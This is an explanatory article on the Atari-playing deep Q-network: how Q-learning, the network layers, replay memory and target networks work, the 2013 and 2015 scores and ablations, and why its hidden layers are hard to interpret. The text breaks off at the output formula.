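# Deep Q-networks: how the Atari-playing network works and what is known of its learned representations

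## Learning to play from screen and score: the background

A deep Q-network (DQN) is an artificial neural network that learns to play video games by trial and error. It first appeared in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, who trained it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The only information the network received about each game was the screen image, the changes in score, a signal when the game ended and the set of available joystick moves. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), also by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, reported that a larger version played at a level broadly comparable to a professional games tester's across 49 games, with the same network design and settings for every game.

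The network learns a long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can print them all out, but they are unlabeled. Researchers therefore call DQN a black box, meaning that they can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand its internal workings. Many of them have tried to find out what its inner layers represent. To follow that work, one first needs to understand the quantity the network computes, called a Q-value.

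### States, rewards and Q-values

DQN uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time-step the game is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the game moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. In the Atari games the reward is usually the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is a stretch of play from the start to "game over".

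The agent's only feedback on its actions is the reward, whereas in supervised learning, the more common method, a teacher supplies the correct output for every input. In an Atari game, thousands of time-steps can pass between an action and its effect on the score. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls the resulting difficulty credit assignment, since the learner has to work out which of its earlier moves deserve credit for a point or blame for a loss.

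The agent's aim is to make its return as large as possible. The return is the sum of future rewards, each discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per time-step:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored immediately. Researchers judge agents on the game's undiscounted score, but Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally reach higher undiscounted scores when they train on the discounted sum, which discourages them from putting off scoring.

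The Q-value, or action-value, of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The state value is the highest Q-value in that state. An agent with the true Q-values would not need a plan or a model of the game, because it could choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

True Q-values have a property that makes it possible to learn them. If *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *s′* the state that follows, then

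Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in the next state, and E stands for the average over whatever chance the game involves. This is the Bellman equation. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the best action available next.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns the equation into a procedure. The agent keeps a table with one cell for every pair of state and action, filled at first with arbitrary numbers. After each step of play it works out the right-hand side of the equation from what just happened, and calls the result the target. Then it moves the cell a fraction α (the step size) of the way towards the target:

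Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the agent fires a shot and earns a reward of 1. The table lists a value of 15 for firing in that state and 17 for the best action in the next state. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 17 = 17.83, so the old estimate was 2.83 below the target. With a step size of 0.1, the agent corrects a tenth of that gap, which raises the cell from 15 to 15.283 and leaves every other cell unchanged.

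The 17 is itself an estimate from the same table, and may be a poor one. Q-learning corrects one estimate using another, which researchers call bootstrapping. This works because each target also includes a real reward. The cells just before a reward become accurate first, then the cells before those, and over many episodes the information spreads back to the moves that set the reward up.

The target also uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent actually takes a different one. This makes Q-learning "off-policy", meaning that the agent can learn the values of good play while playing differently. It usually follows an ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise, so that it keeps trying actions that currently look bad.

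Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the numbers in the table converge to the true Q-values with probability 1. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that every action is tried in every state infinitely often. It also assumes that the values are stored in a table, and Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly with any other representation.

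### The Atari games as a test

The agent plays the games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a software framework that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) describe in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. It runs the original game code on an emulator and presents each game as a reinforcement-learning problem. Each frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in up to 128 colours, and the console produces 60 frames a second. The joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, which makes 18 possible actions. In the seven games of the 2013 paper, the number of valid actions ranged from 4 to 18.

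ALE can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later, so an experimenter can return to the same moment and try something different. In the original version, every game starts in the same state and the actions determine everything that follows. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore, in principle, reach a high score by memorising a good sequence of joystick moves, without using the screen. They added an optional random element to a later version for this reason. A high score in the original version is thus weaker evidence than it looks that an agent has learned to respond to what is on the screen.

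A single screen does not show the full state of the game. A still picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Some objects are missing from some frames because game designers drew them only on every other frame and relied on the slow fading of 1970s television screens to hide the flicker. The contents of the console's 128 bytes of working memory, together with the joystick input, determine what happens next, but DQN has no access to that memory. Mnih and colleagues formally define the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far. In practice, they give the network a short stack of recent frames, which is enough to show motion.

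A table would not work here. The 128 bytes of memory are 1,024 bits, which can take about 10³⁰⁸ configurations. Tesauro had already ruled out a table for backgammon, which has a little over 10²⁰ positions. Most of the memory configurations never occur in play, but a table would fail even on those that do, because each cell is updated only when the agent visits that exact state. If one alien moves by one pixel, the agent needs a different row of the table, which contains nothing learned from the previous one.

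### From a table to a network

The solution is function approximation, in which the agent computes Q-values with a formula instead of storing one for every state. The formula contains adjustable numbers, called weights, and the agent learns by changing them. After each step, it forms the same target as before and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the squared difference between the formula's output and the target. Because all states share the weights, an update for one screen also changes the Q-values for others, which helps when the screens call for similar play and does harm when they don't.

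The simplest such formula is linear, meaning that the Q-value is a weighted sum of features that a person has chosen to read off the screen. Bellemare and colleagues tried this when they introduced ALE, using a close relative of Q-learning called SARSA(λ). Their most basic feature set divided the screen into a 16 by 14 grid and recorded whether each of the 128 colours was present in each tile, which gave 28,672 yes-or-no features. With another set, they tried to detect objects and encode their position and speed. The learning agents beat simple baselines, such as random play or holding down one action, in 40 of 55 games. The margins were often modest. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the best learner averaged 665 points against 451 for the best baseline, while a program that used the emulator to search ahead reached 5,132.

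Surprisingly, Bellemare and colleagues found that an agent that read the console's memory directly did no better than those that worked from the picture, though the memory holds the actual state of the game. They suggest that the image contains structure that is hard to extract from the raw bits. A simple formula can't always use the information present in a list of numbers.

Linear learners are easy to interpret. Each weight belongs to a feature, such as "red in the top left tile", and its size shows how much that feature adds to an action's value. But people have to design the features, and the object-detecting set, which did reasonably well on the games used to tune it, did much worse on new ones. (Later hand-designed features came close to DQN's performance in several games.) A neural network learns its own features from the data, but they don't come with descriptions of what they represent.

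Such a network consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In DQN that function is the rectifier, max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 has a sum of −2, so its output, called its activation, is 0. If the second input drops to 0, the sum and the activation are both 1. Without the bend at zero, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum, no more capable than a linear learner.

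Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its input. Hidden layers are simply the layers between the input and the output. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every activation from the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share one small set of weights, called a filter. In effect, the filter slides across the image and produces a map of where its pattern occurs and how strongly. A filter that responds to a small bright square will respond to the ball in Pong anywhere on the screen, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect the ball separately in each position. Further convolutional layers take these maps as input and can respond to larger arrangements of patterns.

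### Earlier networks, and the danger of divergence

Neural networks had played games from learned values long before DQN. The best-known example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Tesauro built in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself, adjusting its weights after each move to bring its previous estimate of the outcome closer to its new one. After 200,000 games, a version with 40 hidden units that received only the number of checkers at each location matched Tesauro's previous program, which had trained on expert games. With expert-designed features added, TD-Gammon came close to the best human players, losing a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Tesauro also examined the weights leading into the hidden units by eye, which was still feasible with 40 units and a backgammon board. He found spatially organised patterns that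 corresponded roughly to what an expert might call useful features.

Attempts to repeat the backgammon success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force the program to explore. Aske Plaat, a games researcher at Leiden, recalls in the preface to his textbook *Learning to Play* that before the Atari result of 2013, people in his field widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games.

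There was also a theoretical worry, which Watkins and Dayan had flagged, that Q-learning can diverge when an approximator replaces the table, with its estimates growing without limit. Suppose, for example, that the formula has a single weight *w* and gives one state the value *w* and the next state the value 2*w*. No reward ever comes, so both true values are zero. With γ at 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2*w*, or 1.98*w*. That is higher than *w*, so the update raises *w*, which raises the target by even more. Starting from 1 with a step size of 0.1, *w* goes to 1.098, then to about 1.206, and it keeps growing as long as the agent keeps learning from that one transition. This can't happen with a table, because raising one state's value doesn't change the next state's value.

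The toy formula is linear, so the trouble can start without nonlinearity. It requires function approximation together with bootstrapping and off-policy learning, a combination researchers call the deadly triad. Neural networks add difficulties because changing their weights can affect their estimates in ways that are much harder to foresee. For years most work in the field stayed with linear formulas, which had better guarantees.

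One method, neural fitted Q-iteration, did train neural networks stably. Martin Riedmiller, who later co-authored the DQN work, published it in 2005. It computes targets for a whole stored collection of experience, fits the network to them, then repeats with new targets from the fitted network. Mnih and colleagues object that this means training a network from scratch hundreds of times, which is too slow for a large one. When researchers applied the method to camera images, they first trained a separate network to compress each image into a few numbers, then learned values from those numbers. DQN has no separate compression stage. The reward signal trains every layer, so training pushes the hidden layers to keep whatever helps predict future score but doesn't particularly push them to keep anything else.

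DQN contains all three parts of the deadly triad, but it learned to play many Atari games, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) observes. The 2015 paper traces the instability of earlier attempts to several causes. Successive frames are nearly alike, so the network learns from long runs of similar examples. A small change in the Q-values can change the policy, and with it the experience that the agent collects next. The targets also shift whenever the estimates do, as in the toy case. DQN counters these problems with a replay memory of past experience, from which the network learns in random order, and a target network, an older copy of the network that keeps the targets fixed for a while.

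## How the deep Q-network is built and trained

The replay memory and the target network are used only during training. A trained DQN is a fixed formula that takes in four small grey pictures and outputs one Q-value for each available joystick move. It is easiest to understand by following a single moment of play through the network that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015.

### Preparing the screen

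A short program with no learned parts simplifies each colour frame before it reaches the network. For every pixel, the program keeps the higher colour value from the current and previous frames, so flickering objects show up every time. It then keeps only the brightness of each pixel (the luminance) and rescales the picture to 84 by 84. Finally, it stacks the result with the three pictures before it, which gives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

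The agent receives only every fourth frame from the emulator and repeats its last action in between, so the pictures in the stack are four frames apart and together cover about a fifth of a second. The network has no other memory, so an enemy that left the screen a second ago does not appear in its input. Mnih and colleagues report that the method also works with stacks of three or five pictures.

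Converting the frames to greyscale makes the task harder. Many Atari games draw each type of object in its own colour, and the earlier linear learners received each of the 128 colours as a separate input, which came close to giving them a map of each type of object. DQN has to learn to distinguish objects in greyscale images.

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues prepared the screen more crudely, by converting it to grey, shrinking it and cropping it to a square that roughly covered the playing area. The lasers in Space Invaders blinked in time with the four-frame interval and vanished from the input, so for that game alone the agent acted on every third frame. The 2015 version, which takes the maximum over two frames, uses every fourth frame in all games.

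### From pixels to Q-values

The first layer has 32 filters. Each covers a square of 8 by 8 pixels in all four pictures, so it has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights, plus a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum. Because a filter spans all four pictures, it can respond to movement. For example, a filter with positive weights at one spot in the newest picture and negative weights at the same spot in the oldest responds to something bright that has just arrived there.

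The filter moves across the picture in steps of four pixels, a distance called the stride. Along a row of 84 pixels, its left edge can sit at pixel 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 76, which makes 20 positions. In general, a filter of width *f* with stride *s* has

(n − f) / s + 1

positions along an input of width *n*. For the first layer this is (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20, so each filter produces a 20 by 20 map. The second layer has 64 filters of 4 by 4 with a stride of 2, and (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9. The third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 with a stride of 1, and (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7. Every filter in these two layers covers all the maps from the layer before, and a rectifier follows each layer.

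The third layer outputs a block of 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers. The last hidden layer is fully connected, so each of its 512 units receives all of these numbers, and it also uses the rectifier. The output layer computes one Q-value for each valid action. The table gives the arithmetic for a game that uses all 18 actions. Its last column shows how much of the 84 by 84 picture can affect a single unit.

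| Layer | Filters or units | Stride | Output | Weights and biases | Input patch per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 32 filters, 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 = 12,800 | 8,224 | 8 × 8 |
| Convolutional 2 | 64 filters, 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 = 5,184 | 32,832 | 20 × 20 |
| Convolutional 3 | 64 filters, 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 | 36,928 | 36 × 36 |
| Last hidden layer | 512 units | – | 512 | 1,606,144 | whole picture |
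| Output | 18 units | – | 18 | 9,234 | whole picture |

The network has 1,693,362 adjustable parameters, about 95% of them in the last hidden layer. Unlike the convolutional layers, this layer has a separate weight for every feature at every position. The network therefore has to learn separately how a ball in the top left corner and a ball in the bottom right corner affect the expected score, even though one filter can detect both.

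The patch sizes follow from the strides. A second-layer unit takes in four neighbouring first-layer positions in each direction. Their patches are 8 pixels wide and start 4 pixels apart, so together they span 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels. Neighbouring second-layer units are 8 pixels apart in the input, and a third-layer unit takes in three of them in each direction, which gives 20 + 2 × 8 = 36. A 36-by-36 patch covers less than a fifth of the picture's area. The paddle at the bottom of the Breakout screen and the top row of bricks are too far apart for any convolutional unit to respond to both, so only the last hidden layer can combine them.

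The output layer has no rectifier, so each Q-value is simply a weighted sum of the 512 activations *h*₁ to *h*₅₁₂ plus a bias:

Q(s, a) = b(a) + w₁(a) h₁ + w₂(a) h₂ + … + w₅₁₂(a) h₅₁₂

Those 512 numbers must therefore contain everything the network uses to choose between actions, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This makes the last hidden layer an obvious place to look for the network's representation of the game, and Mnih and colleagues used it for their map of Space Invaders states.

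Some earlier networks took the action as part of the input and computed a single Q-value, so the agent had to run the network once for each action. The deep Q-network has one output per action, so a single run gives all the Q-values.

Mnih and colleagues give an example of these outputs from Pong, where the agent controls the paddle on the right. While the ball was moving towards the paddle, all actions had values of about 0.7. As the ball came closer, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have meant missing the ball and losing a point. After the paddle hit the ball, the values climbed towards 1 as the agent came close to scoring. For much of the game, then, the Q-values vary little between actions, except at a few critical moments when the choice of action determines play.

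The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers instead of three. The first had 16 filters of 8 by 8 and the second had 32 filters of 4 by 4, with the same strides as in the later network. The last hidden layer had 256 units. With 18 actions, the network had about 681,000 weights and biases, or 40% of the later total. Each unit in its second convolutional layer covered a patch of the input image 20 pixels wide.

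Researchers still use the 2015 design. The agents in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have the same three convolutional layers and 512 units, and those in *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) receive the same stack of four 84×84-pixel greyscale images.

### The loss

Before training, the weights are random, so the Q-values are meaningless. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's error. The agent stores its experience as transitions, each consisting of a state *s*, the action *a*, the reward *r* and the next state *s′*. For one transition, the loss is

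L(θ) = [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

where θ stands for all the weights of the network in training and θ⁻ for those of the target network. The bracket contains the same difference between target and estimate as the table version of Q-learning, and γ is 0.99. If the episode ended with this transition, there is no next state and the target is just *r*.

A standard procedure called backpropagation works out the gradient, ∇Q(s, a; θ), which lists how much the Q-value would change if each weight rose slightly. The update is then

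θ ← θ + α [ target − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The weights with the most influence on the Q-value change the most. In a table, the gradient is 1 for the visited cell and 0 for every other cell, so the update reduces to the ordinary Q-learning rule. In practice, Mnih and colleagues averaged the update over 32 transitions and used RMSProp, which also adjusts each weight's step size according to the size of its recent gradients.

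The update treats the target as a constant, although the target also comes from a network and changes during training.

### The training loop

The published algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The agent picks an action with the ε-greedy rule. At first ε is 1, so play is entirely random. It falls steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stays there.
2. The emulator carries out the action and returns the new screen and the change in score. The program turns any positive reward into 1 and any negative reward into −1.
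3. The program adds the transition to the replay memory, which holds the most recent million and discards the oldest to make room.
4. It draws 32 transitions at random from the memory, computes a target for each using the target network, and updates the weights of the main network.
5. At regular intervals, it copies the weights of the main network into the target network. In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, this happens once every 10,000 decisions.

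A random draw from the replay memory mixes moments from many episodes, which breaks up the long runs of similar frames. The memory also weakens the feedback loop between the policy and the data. Without it, if moving left has the highest Q-value, most of the training data come from the left side of the screen. If a small update then makes moving right look better, the data come from the other side, and the network can swing back and forth or get stuck. A memory of a million transitions changes slowly, so the training data shift gradually. Each transition can also contribute to many updates, so the agent learns more from the same amount of play.

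Replay requires an off-policy method such as Q-learning, because the older transitions come from earlier policies. Mnih and colleagues point out as a weakness that the memory samples all transitions with equal probability and discards them by age alone, so rare, informative transitions get no more weight than uneventful ones.

The target network keeps the targets from shifting with every update. An update that raises Q(s, a) often raises the values of the next state too, because the two screens look so similar, but this doesn't affect the targets until the weights are next copied to the target network.

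In the toy example of divergence, where the two states have values *w* and 2*w*, a target network slows the runaway growth but doesn't stop it. If *w* starts at 1, the target for the first state is 1.98. The target network keeps it at 1.98 until the next copy, so *w* cannot rise above that. After the copy, the target can be as high as 1.98 × 1.98, or about 3.92, and *w* starts rising again.

Now suppose the game ends after the second state, and the agent also replays this final transition. Its target is 0, and its estimate is 2*w*. With a step size of 0.1 and no target network, the first transition raises *w* from 1 to 1.098, and the final one lowers it to about 0.66. Alternating between them brings *w* to zero, the correct value. Here the replay memory fixes the problem by keeping the agent from learning repeatedly from one transition alone. Replay doesn't guarantee this for a full-sized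 network, and Mnih and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Clipping the rewards and the errors

Step 2 of the loop clips rewards, which discards information about the score. Some Atari games award points in ones and others in hundreds, so without clipping, the errors would differ too much in size for a single step size to suit every game. With clipping, a hit worth 10 points and a hit worth 200 give the agent the same reward. Its Q-values therefore estimate a discounted count of scoring events, minus penalties, rather than game points. Since no reward exceeds 1, and 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, no true Q-value can exceed 100.

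In games with a life counter, the 2015 version also treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. The target for that moment is the immediate reward alone, as if no more points could follow. This gives the agent a reason to stay alive even in games where dying does not lower the score. It also means that training uses a little information from the emulator, the life count, in addition to the screen and the score.

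DQN also clips each error to the range from −1 to 1, which limits the effect of any one surprising transition. In the earlier Q-learning example, an error of 2.83 raised the estimate from 15 to 15.283. With clipping and the same step size, the estimate would rise only to 15.1. In the network, the error multiplies the gradient for every weight, so clipping would reduce that transition's contribution to about 35% of its original size. An error of 283 would also be clipped to 1, while an error of 0.5 would not change. This is equivalent to using a squared-error loss for errors within this range and an absolute-error loss for those outside it. Mnih and colleagues found that clipping made training more stable.

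They also needed a way to check progress during training. The average score fluctuates a lot, because a small change in the weights can send the agent to quite different parts of the game. In 2013, they therefore collected a fixed set of states before training and tracked the highest Q-value in each, averaged over the set. That average rose smoothly, and none of their runs diverged, even though the 2013 algorithm had no separate target network. A smooth rise is good evidence that the estimates aren't growing out of control, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

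### What "50 million frames" means

Mnih and colleagues trained each 2015 network for 50 million frames, which they describe as around 38 days of game experience. The two figures agree if a "frame" here is one on which the agent chose an action. Each of these stands for four emulator frames, so the total is 200 million emulator frames, which last 38.6 days at 60 frames a second. Fifty million emulator frames would last only 9.6 days. If the frames in the replay memory are also ones on which the agent chose an action, the memory holds about 18.5 hours of play.

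Other researchers count emulator frames, so their figures are four times as large for the same amount of experience. For example, *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* equates 1.25 million decisions with 5 million frames. The agent skips frames so that it can play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time, since running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network.

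### The scores in 2013 and 2015

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues trained the smaller network for 10 million frames on each of seven games, then measured its average score while it took a random action 5% of the time. The human scores are medians for an expert player after about two hours of practice on each game. The "earlier learner" column gives the better score from two linear methods.

| Game | Random play | Earlier learner | DQN (2013) | Human |
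|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN outscored both linear methods on every game and the human on three. In Space Invaders, however, a method that evolved its networks and relied on a hand-built object detector scored 1,720 in its best episode, compared with 1,075 in DQN's best. DQN fell furthest short of the human in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues attribute to these games requiring strategies that extend over long periods.

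The 2015 test covered 49 games. Mnih and colleagues chose the training settings by an informal search on only five of the games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), then used the same settings for all 49. They also used the same network design throughout, but trained a new network from scratch for each game. The network trained on Breakout therefore cannot play Pong, as Hanna, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out in a lecture.

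Each trained agent played 30 episodes of up to five minutes, again with 5% random actions and a random start to each episode. This randomness makes it harder to score well with a memorised sequence of moves. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes, with the sound off and no pausing or saving.

DQN outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. To compare it with the tester, Mnih and colleagues used a human-normalized score:

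100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play thus scores 0% and the human tester 100%. DQN scored above 75%, the threshold for calling it "broadly comparable" to a human, on 29 of the 49 games.

The percentages can mislead because they depend on how well one person played after two hours. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists average reference scores for Boxing of 12.1 points for a human and 0.1 for a random player, so each extra point adds more than 8 percentage points. In Private Eye, the gap is almost 70,000 points. An agent can therefore reach several hundred per cent in one game with a modest lead in points, but stay near zero in another despite real progress.

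Breakout was among DQN's best games. The agent learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball destroyed many bricks as it bounced around. The predicted state value was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through, and passed 23 after the breakthrough. The rise came before most of the points, so the network had learned to associate a nearly finished tunnel with future reward.

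Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, came last in the ranking. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *deep q networks explained* says that the player must get past several obstacles to earn the first reward, which random play almost never manages. Without that reward, every target is a discounted copy of another estimate, so the network cannot learn which moves are good.

### Removing one part at a time

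Mnih and colleagues also tested how much each component contributes. They trained the network on five games with and without replay, and with and without a separate target network. In another test, they kept both but replaced the entire network with a single linear layer. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, gives the resulting scores, rounded to whole points:

| Game | Linear layer, replay and target network | Network alone | Network, target network only | Network, replay only | Network, both |
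|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay makes the biggest difference in most games. In Breakout, adding replay alone raises the score from 3 to 241, while adding the target network alone raises it only to 10. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, call the loss of performance without replay "severe". Seaquest is an exception, where the target network alone helps more than replay alone. In all five games, the gain from using both is larger than the sum of the separate gains, so each part seems to work better when the other is present.

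According to Mnih and colleagues, the linear learner in this test had both replay and a target network, while the bare deep network had neither. Brunskill compares these two and remarks that a deep network on its own sometimes made performance worse. The fair comparison for the linear learner is with the full DQN in the last column, which scored more than three times as high in every game and about a hundred times as high in Breakout. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the convolutional layers, because the linear learner also lacked the fully connected hidden layer and every rectifier. It would have been useful to test a network with hidden layers but no convolution as well.

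These runs lasted 10 million frames, a fifth of the main training. Mnih and colleagues tried three step sizes, evaluated each agent every 250,000 frames and reported its highest average score. An agent that played well and then got much worse would still be listed with its best score, so the table may understate how unstable the reduced versions were.

### Later agents

Most of DQN's successors changed one part of this design. Double DQN, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. If two actions are both worth 10 and the network rates them at 9 and 11, the maximum in the target is 11, so errors push the targets upwards. Double DQN uses the main network to pick the best next action and the target network to estimate its value. Prioritized replay draws more often on transitions the network can learn more from,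 and dueling networks compute the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action. *Rainbow* (2017) combined these changes with several others, such as predicting a distribution of returns instead of a single average. Bista (2026) also covers these additions in *Reinforcement Learning*. Plaat describes a 2020 agent that succeeded on 57 games with the help of a meta-controller, which adjusts how the agent explores. By autumn 2025, according to Parr (2025) in *DQN and Atari Games*, the most popular method in reinforcement learning was PPO, which trains a policy directly alongside a value estimate. Researchers still use hard Atari games as a test, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports results on ten of them after 200 million emulator frames, the same amount of play as DQN had in 2015. *AtariBench* (2026) compared agents trained on a single game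 with general-purpose AI models that take in images and text, and the single-game agents came first in 14 of 16 games over 30 seconds of play.

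## Why the hidden layers are hard to interpret, and why researchers try

Researchers can read a trained DQN's weights, record every activation during play, feed the network the same screen as often as they like, or switch off a unit and see what happens to the score. DQN is a black box only in the sense that nobody assigned a meaning to any hidden unit, not in the common engineering sense of a sealed device. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, call deep networks "inscrutable black boxes" and complain that researchers lack the tools to do more than test an agent from the outside.

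If unit 137 in the last hidden layer has a weight of 0.4 to the output for "fire", each extra point of activation adds 0.4 to the value of firing. It is harder to work out when the unit is active, because that depends on 3,136 incoming weights. Each weight applies to a convolutional unit that itself depends on a 36-by-36-pixel patch of the four input frames. None of these units is labelled with what it represents, such as "alien" or "shield".

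One can write an exact formula for what the network does with a given screen. As long as the same rectifiers are on, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 28,224 input numbers plus a constant. But a small change on the screen can switch some of the 21,632 rectifiers on or off, and then a different sum applies. A complete list of these sums would describe the network perfectly but would be far too long to use.

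### What "understanding the network" could mean

People who want to understand DQN may be asking quite different questions, as the game Seaquest illustrates. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing with a diver aboard refills the tank, but surfacing without one costs a life.

One question is what the hidden layer encodes, for example whether someone could tell from the activations alone that a diver is aboard. Another is what information the network uses, because a fact can be present in the activations without affecting any Q-value. A third is what strategy results over a whole game, such as whether the submarine goes out of its way to collect divers. Watching the agent play answers much of this third question without examining the network's internals.

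Explaining why DQN learned that strategy requires looking at the game's rules and the training procedure, because the reason isn't visible in the trained weights. DQN scores about 5,000 points in Seaquest, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Zahavy and colleagues attribute the gap to the timing of the rewards. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, but collecting divers earns points only once the submarine has six of them and surfaces, and reward clipping then shrinks the bonus.

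Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that a copy matching only a system's inputs and outputs preserves what the system computes but not how. For example, two networks could dig the same tunnel in Breakout using quite different hidden units.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that researchers across the field call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and that the word covers several distinct aims. He separated transparency, where a person can follow the model's own workings, from explanations added afterwards. He also denied that simple types of model are automatically more transparent than neural networks. In the linear Atari learner, for example, every weight has a label, but nobody could add up all 28,672 features in their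 head to predict the next move.

Lipton's complaint that "interpretability" is vague is fair, but it doesn't make the research pointless. Researchers can test whether the oxygen level can be read from the last hidden layer without agreeing on what the word means. The vagueness does harm when someone shows that a layer encodes the oxygen level and then claims to have explained how the agent plays.

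### Sources of the difficulty

In ordinary image recognition, researchers can at least tell from the labels which distinctions the network had to learn. DQN has only the reward, which Mnih and colleagues describe as "frequently sparse, noisy and delayed". The loss has no term for game objects such as balls or submarines. A unit that detects the ball may emerge because it helps reduce the errors, but a unit that responds to a mixture of ball, wall and paddle that has no name could work equally well.

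Nor does training require the network to keep each fact in its own unit. Suppose *p* is the position of the paddle, *b* is the position of the ball, and two units have the activations

h₁ = p + b and h₂ = p + 2b

Neither unit represents the paddle or the ball alone. Yet 2h₁ − h₂ = p and h₂ − h₁ = b, so the next layer can recover both positions with weighted sums. If p is 3 and b is 5, the activations are 8 and 13, and the weighted sums give 3 and 5. Someone examining the units one at a time would find that both respond to both objects, and might conclude that the layer has mixed the two positions irretrievably. In a layer of 512 units, a single fact can be spread over hundreds of them.

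Screens that look alike can also call for different actions. In Seaquest, only a few pixels show whether a diver is aboard, but they determine whether surfacing is a good idea. Zahavy and colleagues add that two similar-looking states may be many moves apart. They think this could explain why networks like DQN have no pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values and so lose fine detail. Such small differences also make the units harder to study, because averaging the screens that activate a unit may blur away the few pixels that matter.

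A single screenshot doesn't show movement, so it is an incomplete record of the network's input. A unit that responds only to a ball moving upwards would seem erratic to a researcher who looked only at the latest of the four frames in the input.

The training data change with the policy, so the hidden units were shaped partly by screens from earlier policies, some of which the finished agent may never visit. Researchers also usually collect screens by letting the finished agent play, so its habits affect which features appear together. If it always surfaces when its oxygen runs low, then low oxygen and a position near the surface occur together in most of the recordings, and it is hard to tell which one a unit responds to. To separate them, researchers have to create screens where only one changes.

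The Q-values themselves are of limited help because they give the expected return but not the reason for it. A value of 0.9 for "up" in Pong means the network predicts a point fairly soon. It doesn't show whether that prediction depends on the ball's direction, the opponent's position or something else on the screen.

### The algebra of the output

The last step of the network is simple enough to check by hand. The output formula in compact form is

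Q(s, a) = w_a · h(s) + b_a

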